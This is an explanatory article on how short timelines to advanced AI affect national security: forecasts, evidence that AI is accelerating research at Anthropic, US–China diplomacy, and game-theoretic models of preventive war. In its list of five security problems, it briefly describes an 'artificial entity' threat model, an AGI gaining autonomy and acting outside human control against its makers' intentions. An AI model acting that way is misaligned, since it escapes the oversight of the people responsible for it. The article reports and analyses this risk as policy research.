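# Geopolitical and national-security consequences of short timelines to advanced AI

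## What are short timelines, and why are they a matter of national security?

Artificial intelligence (AI) timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability. People with short timelines expect AI that matches or exceeds human experts within a few years, usually by about 2030. Mitre and Predd of RAND, an American research organisation that works on defence and public policy, recall in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that a decade ago few people expected to see such systems in their lifetime. Governments now have to consider that they may come soon. If a machine that can do the work of top engineers, scientists and hackers is only a few years away, it matters a great deal which country has it first and whether anyone else can steal it.

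### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work that skilled people do. A single system that could draft a contract, debug an operating system and plan a clinical trial, each as well as a good professional, would be on its way to qualifying. Authors define the threshold differently. Mitre and Predd count any system that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of tasks. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) sets a much higher bar, describing AGI that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Two people who both predict AGI by 2030 may therefore be predicting different things.

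The commission's version is close to what most authors call superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines this as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The best chess programs easily beat every living player, and a superintelligence would be that far ahead of humans in weapons design, finance, biology and most other fields at once.

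Frontier labs, such as ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable models of their day. Training adjusts an enormous quantity of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored as a file. Anyone who copied the weights of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could run the model on their own machines without having paid to train it. *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, did much to turn this fact into the security argument that a thief who takes the file gets the result of the whole investment.

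Algorithmic insights are the know-how for building and training models. In 2022, for example, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, worked out how best to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more training text, which let labs get a better model for the same money. DeepMind published that result, but by 2024, as Aschenbrenner observed, the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances, so the newer insights are in code, internal documents and employees' memories. A thief can learn some of them just by talking to an employee.

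Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. The chips have become a political issue. In November 2026, for example, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described Nvidia's H200 as the most advanced AI chip that China could buy under American licences, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

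Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one, R1, in January 2025. Nobody needs to steal such a model, and its developer cannot recall it once other people have copies.

### The argument in five claims

Most authors who treat short timelines as a security problem rely on some version of the following chain of reasoning, though they disagree about much else.

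1. AGI or superintelligence will arrive soon.
2. It will bring great military and economic power to those who have it.
3. A lead in AI will last long enough for the leader to make use of it.
4. Rival governments know this and will act on it.
5. Frontier labs and advanced chips are therefore strategic assets, which states will try to guard and their rivals will try to steal or disable.

Each link can fail separately, and the failures have different consequences.

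If AGI arrives later than predicted, the rest of the argument may still be right, but acting on it is less urgent. Aschenbrenner thought that protecting model weights against the most capable intelligence services would take years of work on hardware and data-centre design. On that view, a government that expects AGI in three or four years has to start at once, while one that expects it in 2060 can wait to see how the technology develops.

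The claim about power rests mostly on reasoning about what such systems could do. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a lab announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. An attacker could use such a model to search an enemy's software for flaws on a scale no agency can manage with people. Hendrycks and colleagues argue similarly that a country's stock of AI chips would come to matter to its economy the way the size of its workforce has. The weakness in this reasoning is that AI systems must still be adopted in weapons, factories and ministries. If that takes decades, AGI could exist for a long time before it shifts the balance of power between states.

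The authors disagree most sharply about whether a lead lasts. Aschenbrenner thinks even a few months' lead in superintelligence could be decisive in war. Mitre, citing the political scientist Michael Horowitz, argues from the history of military innovation that being able to adopt a new technology has generally mattered more than inventing it first. If that pattern holds for AI, an army that reorganises quickly around a second-best model could outperform one that owns the best model and uses it badly. There is also a tension in Aschenbrenner's position, which depends on the lead being very valuable even though he believes a rival could wipe it out by copying a file.

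What rivals believe about AGI can do damage even if the earlier claims are false. Mitre points out that governments' beliefs about AGI, and about the advantage of getting there first, could matter as much as the technology. Two states would still spy and race if they wrongly believed that the first to build AGI would dominate the other. Even a true claim has little effect until someone acts on it. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought the Chinese leadership had probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI, and he considered this lucky because it meant the labs had not yet faced the full force of Chinese espionage.

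The conclusion about strategic assets also depends on the assets being scarce and possible to protect. If open-weight models follow a few months behind the best closed ones, stealing a closed model gives the thief only a few months' advantage. If the important insights travel with employees who change jobs, physical security at data centres won't contain them. The assets also belong to private companies. Mitre lists this among the difficulties for Washington, because the government isn't developing the technology itself and first has to find out what it can do.

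Because the claims build on one another, confidence in all of them together should be lower than confidence in any one of them. If each claim has an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one in three. The argument still deserves attention, because Mitre's case for planning requires only that AGI be plausible and its consequences profound, and a one-in-three chance of a shift in world power easily meets that test. The odds do affect which responses make sense. Inexpensive precautions are reasonable even at low odds, but a policy that would be expensive or provocative if any of the claims is false requires much more confidence.

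Some of the dangers don't depend on the whole chain either. A terrorist group that uses a model to help make a virus is a threat whether the United States or China is ahead in AI.

### How the argument reached governments

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, a few months after he left OpenAI. He combines the growth in computing power with gains in algorithmic efficiency of about half an order of magnitude (roughly a factor of three) each year, and extends the trend to AGI in about 2027. In his account, AI systems that can do AI research then help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could lead from AGI to superintelligence very quickly. This would require an industrial build-out, with single data-centre complexes eventually costing a trillion dollars.

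The rest of the essay is about what could go wrong. Aschenbrenner thought the labs guarded their secrets no better than an ordinary software start-up and were in effect handing them to the Chinese Communist Party. He considered controlling systems much smarter than their makers an unsolved but solvable technical problem. He also feared that an authoritarian state with superintelligence could overpower everyone else. An American lead of one to two years would leave time to make the systems safe, he argued, while a lead of a month or two would mean a race with no room for caution. He expected the US government to take over the effort by the end of the decade.

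He kept returning to the comparison with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and it soon appeared in an official document. On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress on the security implications of trade with China, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It used the strictest definition of AGI in circulation. The proposal was first among the ten, out of 32, that the commission considered most important, and all 12 members, from both parties, approved the report. The commission can only make recommendations.

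*Superintelligence Strategy* followed in March 2025. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data (AI Safety Newsletter, *Superintelligence Strategy*). The paper accepted that superintelligence would be a source of overwhelming power but drew a more guarded conclusion than the commission had. It proposed that states compete while keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, and that they rely on a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance. Specialists in international security also took up the subject, with Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) contributing to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race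 and International Security*, a collection that RAND published that September.

By autumn 2026 the term "superintelligence" had entered diplomacy between the United States and China, although in a changed sense. In September Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American government documents would rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence" (*Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi*, 2026). After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, the White House announced that both sides would use the new term and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Both governments also confirmed a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). When the two men met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that they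 had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but he did not define it (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

The administration uses "super intelligence" dialogue to mean a dialogue about AI of any kind, so these announcements don't prove that either president expects machines far beyond human ability. Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen are better evidence that the security argument has gained acceptance, because they don't depend on the meaning of "super intelligence". AsiaOne reported that he called the technological lead of American labs the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computer systems.

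### Five problems for national security

The race with China takes up most of this history, but it is only part of what worries defence analysts. Mitre and Predd set out a wider list in a RAND paper of February 2025, which Mitre presented to the Senate the following month. They distinguished five problems:

- Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly give one side a decisive capability, such as a first cyber strike so thorough that the victim could not strike back in kind.
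- Systemic shifts: as armed forces adopt AGI at scale, it might change what wins wars, for instance by favouring those who hide over those who seek, and so move power towards the states that adapt best.
- Empowered nonexperts: AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that takes people without training through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
- Artificial entities: an AGI might gain enough autonomy to operate as an independent actor in the world, outside human control and against its makers' intentions.
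- Instability: the pursuit of AGI might itself push states towards conflict, through arms build-ups and pre-emptive moves based on misjudging what a rival has or wants.

Only the first of these problems requires a sudden breakthrough, and the danger from nonexperts would remain even if the United States and China became allies. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, an account of Mitre's remarks, records his warning that progress on one problem could make another worse. For example, a government that rushes to build a wonder weapon before its rival has less time to check that the system will stay under control, and it gives the rival a reason to strike early.

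## How soon might advanced AI arrive, and which security arguments depend on the date?

Forecasts from 2026 put advanced AI anywhere between 2027 and about 2050. The forecasters disagree about the evidence and are also predicting different things. A system that can take over AI research is a narrower target than one that beats good professionals in every desk job, and it could arrive much earlier. The date also matters more to some security policies than to others. Protecting a lab's secrets makes sense whether AGI is three years away or twenty, while a government takeover of the labs is hard to justify if there is no hurry.

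### Aschenbrenner's route to 2027

Aschenbrenner measured progress in "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard of his predictions, reconstructs his calculation. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute was growing tenfold a year. About five years of this growth after GPT-4 gives a 100,000-fold increase by 2027.

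To translate growth in inputs into ability, he compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and argued that another jump of the same size would take models to the level of a top graduate student or beyond. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. A model that can think for an hour, search the web and run its own code will outperform the same model answering immediately without tools. These gains come in steps, so he could not extrapolate them as he did the other two.

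The forecasts about inputs and benchmarks have held up well. OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, within months of the essay. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best model scored about 60 percent when Aschenbrenner was writing, and he expected models to master the test within a generation or two. By May 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 94.3 percent. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* offers broader support. The best score on the research group's index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, as one would expect if unhobbling matters.

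The step from effective compute to AGI is weaker. A model can answer nearly every question on a science exam and still be unable to run a laboratory, so the school-grade comparison doesn't show what models will be able to do with another 100,000-fold increase in effective compute. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not yet passed. His political forecasts have been less accurate than his technical ones, and the government project he expected by 2027 or 2028 had not taken shape by the time of the scorecard.

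### Which objections have aged well?

Two months after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, Kannegieter (2024) argued against its 2027 date in *AI Timelines and National Security*, written for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He said Aschenbrenner had assumed away several unsolved problems.

Kannegieter's central objection was that language models match patterns and cannot reason. He pointed out that GPT-4 solved fewer than one in ten arithmetic problems once the numbers reached five digits, and that the best model scored 43 percent on a set of abstract puzzles where humans average 84 percent. Of his arguments, this one has held up worst. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would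 you ruin your career?* (2026). People can still dispute whether this was reasoning, but it is the kind of novel problem he thought models could not handle.

He also expected a shortage of data, citing an estimate that high-quality public text would run out around 2028, and he worried that AI-generated text would contaminate what was left. So far this has not stopped progress. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's internal measurements as confirmation that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, is still yielding gains. Kannegieter's stronger point was that much expertise has never been written down. An experienced negotiator or laboratory technician knows things that appear in no dataset, and AI developers can't easily generate practice problems for skills that nobody knows how to grade.

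His worry about fabricated answers has held up in part. He argued that a research system that invents a result and then builds on it soon produces nothing of use. The best evidence here comes from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and measures their "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is impressive, but a worker who fails half of such tasks needs someone to check the results. Checking a judgement about what to research next takes more effort than checking code that either runs or doesn't.

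Experts can also be too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought her forecast was "much too conservative". By then the measurement had also become very imprecise. METR had few tasks long enough to test Opus 4.6, so the 95 percent confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

### "AI 2027" and its revisions

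The best-known successor to Aschenbrenner's forecast is "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 by a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading lab early in 2027, the automated programmers speed up research, and superintelligence follows within the year. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing. He also said that such a specific story could easily be wrong in its details, and that the group accepted this to have specific claims to discuss.

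The AI 2027 scenario was detailed enough to grade, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numbers for 2025 with actual outcomes in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July they raised the figure to about 75 percent based on further data.

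Their forecasts moved back towards the original dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an "automated coder" as AI so good that a lab would sooner dismiss all its software engineers than give it up. In April Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. Based on newly tested models, he now thought time horizons were doubling every four months, rather than every five and a half. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80 percent reliability, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change is a matter of judgement, and it brings the date forward by roughly six months, since cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings at four months each.

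The group acknowledged this weak point in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows what time horizon full automation requires, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now preferred to start from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, and extend the trend until it reaches the level of an automated coder. Their forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

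Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a larger change to their forecasts in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless labs deliberately slowed down. They mean a system good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at 50 percent. The group changed their minds because of a single piece of outside evidence, METR's report on Anthropic.

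### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, gave METR unusual access in 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

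METR's central estimate, based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, was that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Epoch already considered the earlier period one of fast progress. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had doubled, although it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

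A doubling of pace could have causes other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. People were still running the research, though AI made them much faster, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

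Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the publicly released models alone could still be read as a steady trend with one sudden jump. The acceleration becomes clear once unreleased models are included. Governments that rely on public benchmarks could therefore be among the last to notice it.

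Anthropic's own statements illustrate the difficulty. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In August the company said publicly that AI had made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the confidential version was less definite. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

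How quickly could this compound? Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to infer how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. She now works at METR but took no part in the study. Her reasoning starts from effective compute, whose growth rate is the sum of two others:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency

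If training compute and better algorithms each contribute half of AI progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights these equally, the rate of discovery varies with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up four to nine times. Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find and estimates a speedup of about ten times. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, estimated about twelve.

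Cotra's naive extrapolation from there leads to superintelligence within a year, but it depends heavily on the equal weighting. If experiments on scarce chips are the bottleneck, each further gain in labour achieves less than the one before, and the feedback loop weakens. METR found no obvious obstacle of this kind, but its analysis of bottlenecks is among the material Anthropic removed.

The staff's estimate of twelve supports her less than it seems to. In a survey of AI use published in May, METR (2026) distinguished how fast people finish tasks from the value of what they produce, because people use AI for extra work that was not worth doing before. In July, METR showed that even an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's researchers produced was ambiguous. It could mean that AI makes coding much faster but the extra code adds little, or that AI helps modestly but the extra code is very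 valuable. Controlled trials have their own problems. In early 2025, METR found that developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. A later trial pointed to a speed-up, but METR considered the data very weak because it had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself in October 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational effort. A few weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called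 recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have had newer models in mind or been using the term loosely. The October report deserves more weight than the interview because it gave figures. It is also consistent with METR's lower estimate for the industry.

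On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published another kind of evidence, the company's record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of one) that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that could do no better than choose evenly among four tokens each time would have a perplexity of 4.

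*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. However, the faster fall covers less than a year and could be explained without AI doing research. gw (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, recalls in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The sudden drop could therefore reflect two years of ordinary human research taking effect at once, together with computing power that was already available for it.

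A fall in loss also does not reliably show what a finished model can do. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which most labs use after pretraining to reward a model for succeeding at practice tasks. The broader capability indexes did not break from their trend when OpenAI's loss did. To explain this mismatch, researchers at METR hypothesise that models differ in how well they use longer outputs (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

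AI is probably speeding up research at one leading lab, with a smaller effect across the industry. The evidence is good enough to take seriously the possibility that AI research will be automated in 2027 or 2028. The recent forecasts for 2027 are less independent than they look, because Cotra and the "AI 2027" group both draw on the same report, which is only partly public.

### Why do other forecasts run to 2050?

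In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both answers assume that AI reaches this level this century, so the unconditional dates would be later.

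These dates are compatible with automated AI research in 2027 if progress then slows, or if some occupations take much longer to automate. Even one such occupation would delay the milestone, which covers every occupation. The panel also answered before the autumn's evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI. AI could start to matter for security before 2050, because a system that could find software flaws better than any human would change cyberwarfare even if it did other jobs, such as legal work, poorly.

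Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, is at the early end of the range. The company expects "transformative" AI by 2028, which it associates with a "country of geniuses in a data center". Anthropic has better information than most outsiders, but it also sells the technology, and the early date strengthens its case for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), question how much follows from any of these dates. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, but think changes in people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. However good a model is, a hospital has to rewrite its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes before it can let the model make diagnoses. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check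 and open-ended ones, which is close to the part of Kannegieter's critique that has held up. Their argument is stronger for hospitals, ministries and armies than for AI research and hacking, where small teams can adopt a new model within days and much of the work is already done on computers.

### Four assumptions about time

The arrival date is one of four assumptions that writers on security tend to bundle. The others are how fast AI improves after it reaches AGI, how long the leading country stays ahead, and how quickly a new capability becomes usable power. These can vary independently, so AGI could arrive in 2027 and then improve slowly, giving governments time to adjust, or arrive in 2040 and produce superintelligence within months.

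The last two assumptions have to be considered together, because a lead is useful only if it lasts longer than it takes to exploit. Suppose one country is 18 months ahead. If it can put a new hacking tool to work in six weeks, its rival will have no equivalent for well over a year. But if it needs five years to reorganise its army around AI, the rival will have a comparable model long before the reform is complete. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months and expects armed forces to field new capabilities in "weeks, not years". Its argument that a lead is valuable depends on both. Someone who accepts Kapoor and colleagues' view of institutions could agree with Anthropic's forecast for 2028 and still expect the military balance to shift slowly.

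| Policy | Assumptions it depends on most | Does it make sense if timelines are long? |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger lab security | A lead is worth protecting. A near date makes the work urgent. | Yes, in stages, because the strongest protection takes years to build. |
| Export controls on chips | Computing power produces a lead that lasts long enough to use. | Partly. The gap in chips can compound, but China has more time to build its own industry. |
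| A state project to build AGI | AGI comes soon, improves fast, gives a lasting lead and quickly becomes usable power. | Hardly. The cost and provocation come early, and the benefit is distant. |
| An agreement to slow down | Progress near or after AGI would be too fast to control safely. | Talks and ways of checking compliance, yes. Binding limits could wait. |

An early date for AGI makes a state project seem more urgent but leaves less time to build one, since power stations and secure data centres take years. An agreement between rivals would also take time, because it needs trust and means of verification that don't yet exist. An early date therefore doesn't automatically favour the most drastic response. If AGI is a year or two away, governments have to work mainly with the labs, chips and diplomatic channels they already have.

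Kannegieter warned that leaders who believe a contest for survival will be decided within a few years can justify almost anything, including nationalising labs and shutting out foreign researchers. Some of those steps would damage the research that makes AI safer. He proposed using the extra years he thought were available, but the evidence from 2026 makes those years less certain. Governments can start the measures in the table that are useful whether advanced AI arrives soon or later, and find out how fast the labs are moving. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. That would take few resources and would let at least one government see the evidence that Anthropic removed.

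## Why might fast AI progress make war between great powers more likely?

Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so there is almost always some settlement that both governments would prefer to fighting. Explaining why wars happen therefore requires explaining why governments sometimes fail to reach one. Fast AI progress could make a settlement harder to reach by making one state's defences look like threats, by leading a government to expect that it will soon be much weaker, or by pushing rivals to field systems they haven't made safe.

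### Defences that look like threats

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, even if nobody wants a war. Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain objected that it could only be a weapon of attack. Jervis thought the British were right about the German fleet but failed to see that their own navy threatened Germany.

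He argued that the dilemma is milder when defending is easier than attacking, and when other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. With AI, that distinction is hard to make. A model that finds software flaws for its owner to repair also finds flaws to exploit, and a data centre that designs medicines this month could work on weapons the next. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control for this reason. To separate military from civilian uses, inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets.

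It is much less clear whether AI favours attackers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists ways it might. AI might help an attacker invent new biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile launchers that a rival's nuclear deterrent depends on. It might also make missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

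The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could neutralise a nuclear deterrent. His essay for the collection argues that a disarming attack would have to destroy submarines, launchers and bombers almost simultaneously, using thousands of components that nobody could test together beforehand. The defender could add decoys, and Fearon relays a suggestion to keep missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop agents from smuggling a bomb into a city. Fearon also guesses that AI would help defenders on land, because attackers have to cross open ground under more accurate fire.

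Rendall and colleagues answer that people guessing at the limits of a superintelligence may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. That is a reason for humility, but it doesn't show that a disarming strike would work. Fearon's case also rests on more than human cleverness, because no amount of intelligence can predict a line of attack that a general chooses by tossing a coin in private.

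But governments act on what they believe. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought that if the Soviets got it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Writers on AI are now divided in much the same way. If a government believes that a rival's lead in AI would almost certainly be catastrophic, Fearon's reassurance won't slow it down, and its rivals will see only the build-up.

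Jervis also warned against seeing the dilemma everywhere. Restraint helps with a frightened rival but can be disastrous with one that wants conquest. British leaders in the 1930s were so worried about provoking a frightened Germany that they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

### When waiting means losing

Two states can fight even if they understand each other perfectly. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon traced this to the lack of anyone who can enforce a deal between them. A rising state can promise to be generous later, but both sides know that it will be able to demand more once it is stronger. The declining state may then prefer to fight while its chances are still good. In Fearon's account, it fears "the peace it will have to accept" after its rival has grown, even if it does not fear an attack.

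A small example shows how this works. Two states share a prize worth 1 in every period, indefinitely. Each period counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 today. The winner of a war takes the entire prize from then on. War costs each side 0.1 per period, or 1 in total. The declining state would win now with probability 0.5, so for that state:

value of fighting now = 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4

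Suppose its chance of winning falls to 0.1 next period and stays there. War would then be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0. In Fearon's model the rising state sets the terms in each period and concedes only enough to prevent war, which from then on is nothing. The most it can do to keep the peace is to hand over the whole prize today:

value of peace = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

The declining state fights. Both states would do better with a permanent equal split, worth 5 to each, but neither can guarantee that the split would last.

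If the state's chance of winning falls only to 0.45, war next period would still be worth 3.5. Peace can then be worth as much as 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, which is more than the 4 it would get from fighting now, so the state does not fight. It would fight if its chance were going to fall below about 0.43.

If the full drop from 0.5 to 0.1 is spread over eight equal steps, the rising state can keep the peace by leaving its rival 0.85 of the prize in the first period, 0.80 in the second and so on down to 0.50 in the eighth. After that, it doesn't have to leave anything. The declining state ends up as weak as in the first case, but it would never gain by attacking. The risk of war therefore depends on the speed of a shift in power as well as its size.

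Powell (2006) generalizes this in *War as a Commitment Problem*, where bargaining breaks down if the shift in power within one period is larger than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. This condition doesn't require the rising state to drive the hardest possible bargain. If the rising state gave away everything except what it could secure by war, peace in the first case would be worth 2.8 to the declining state, still well short of 4. But it would then take a sudden fall of about 27 points to cause war, compared with about 7 before.

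The example assumes that each state acts as a single rational player, that both know and agree on the odds, and that victory settles the matter for good. It also assumes that power shifts on its own and that a war would stop the shift. A "period" is the time the two sides need to strike a new bargain, so a year of AI progress could shift power far more per period between governments that barely talk than between governments that negotiate constantly.

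Some historical evidence supports this mechanism. Fearon cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor's judgement that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Fearon doesn't think this fear caused the First World War by itself, but it made them more willing to risk war.

### Could AI shift power that fast?

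If AI takes over its own development within a year or two and the results quickly become military power, a rival could be in something like the first case. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to this situation and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state reaches superintelligence. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, makes a similar case in his essay for the RAND collection. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of work on deterrence theory, diplomacy and contacts between the two militaries. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, and a state that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first.

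Nuclear weapons are the best reason to doubt this. In the example, raising the cost of war from 0.1 to 0.4 per period cuts the value of fighting to 1, which is no more than the value of peace, and the cost of a nuclear war would be far higher. Nuclear weapons also limit how much a state loses by falling behind. Fearon's later essay makes this point with North Korea, whose economy is minuscule beside those of China and the United States but whose nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. On this view, an AI-driven boom in one country would not let it dictate terms to a nuclear-armed rival.

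Slow adoption would also reduce the risk of war, because it turns one large drop in a state's relative power into many small ones. Fearon imagines an AI with a brilliant design for drone swarms. People would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of details and train an army to use the drones. This argument is less reassuring about cyberattacks than about armies, because software needs no new factories.

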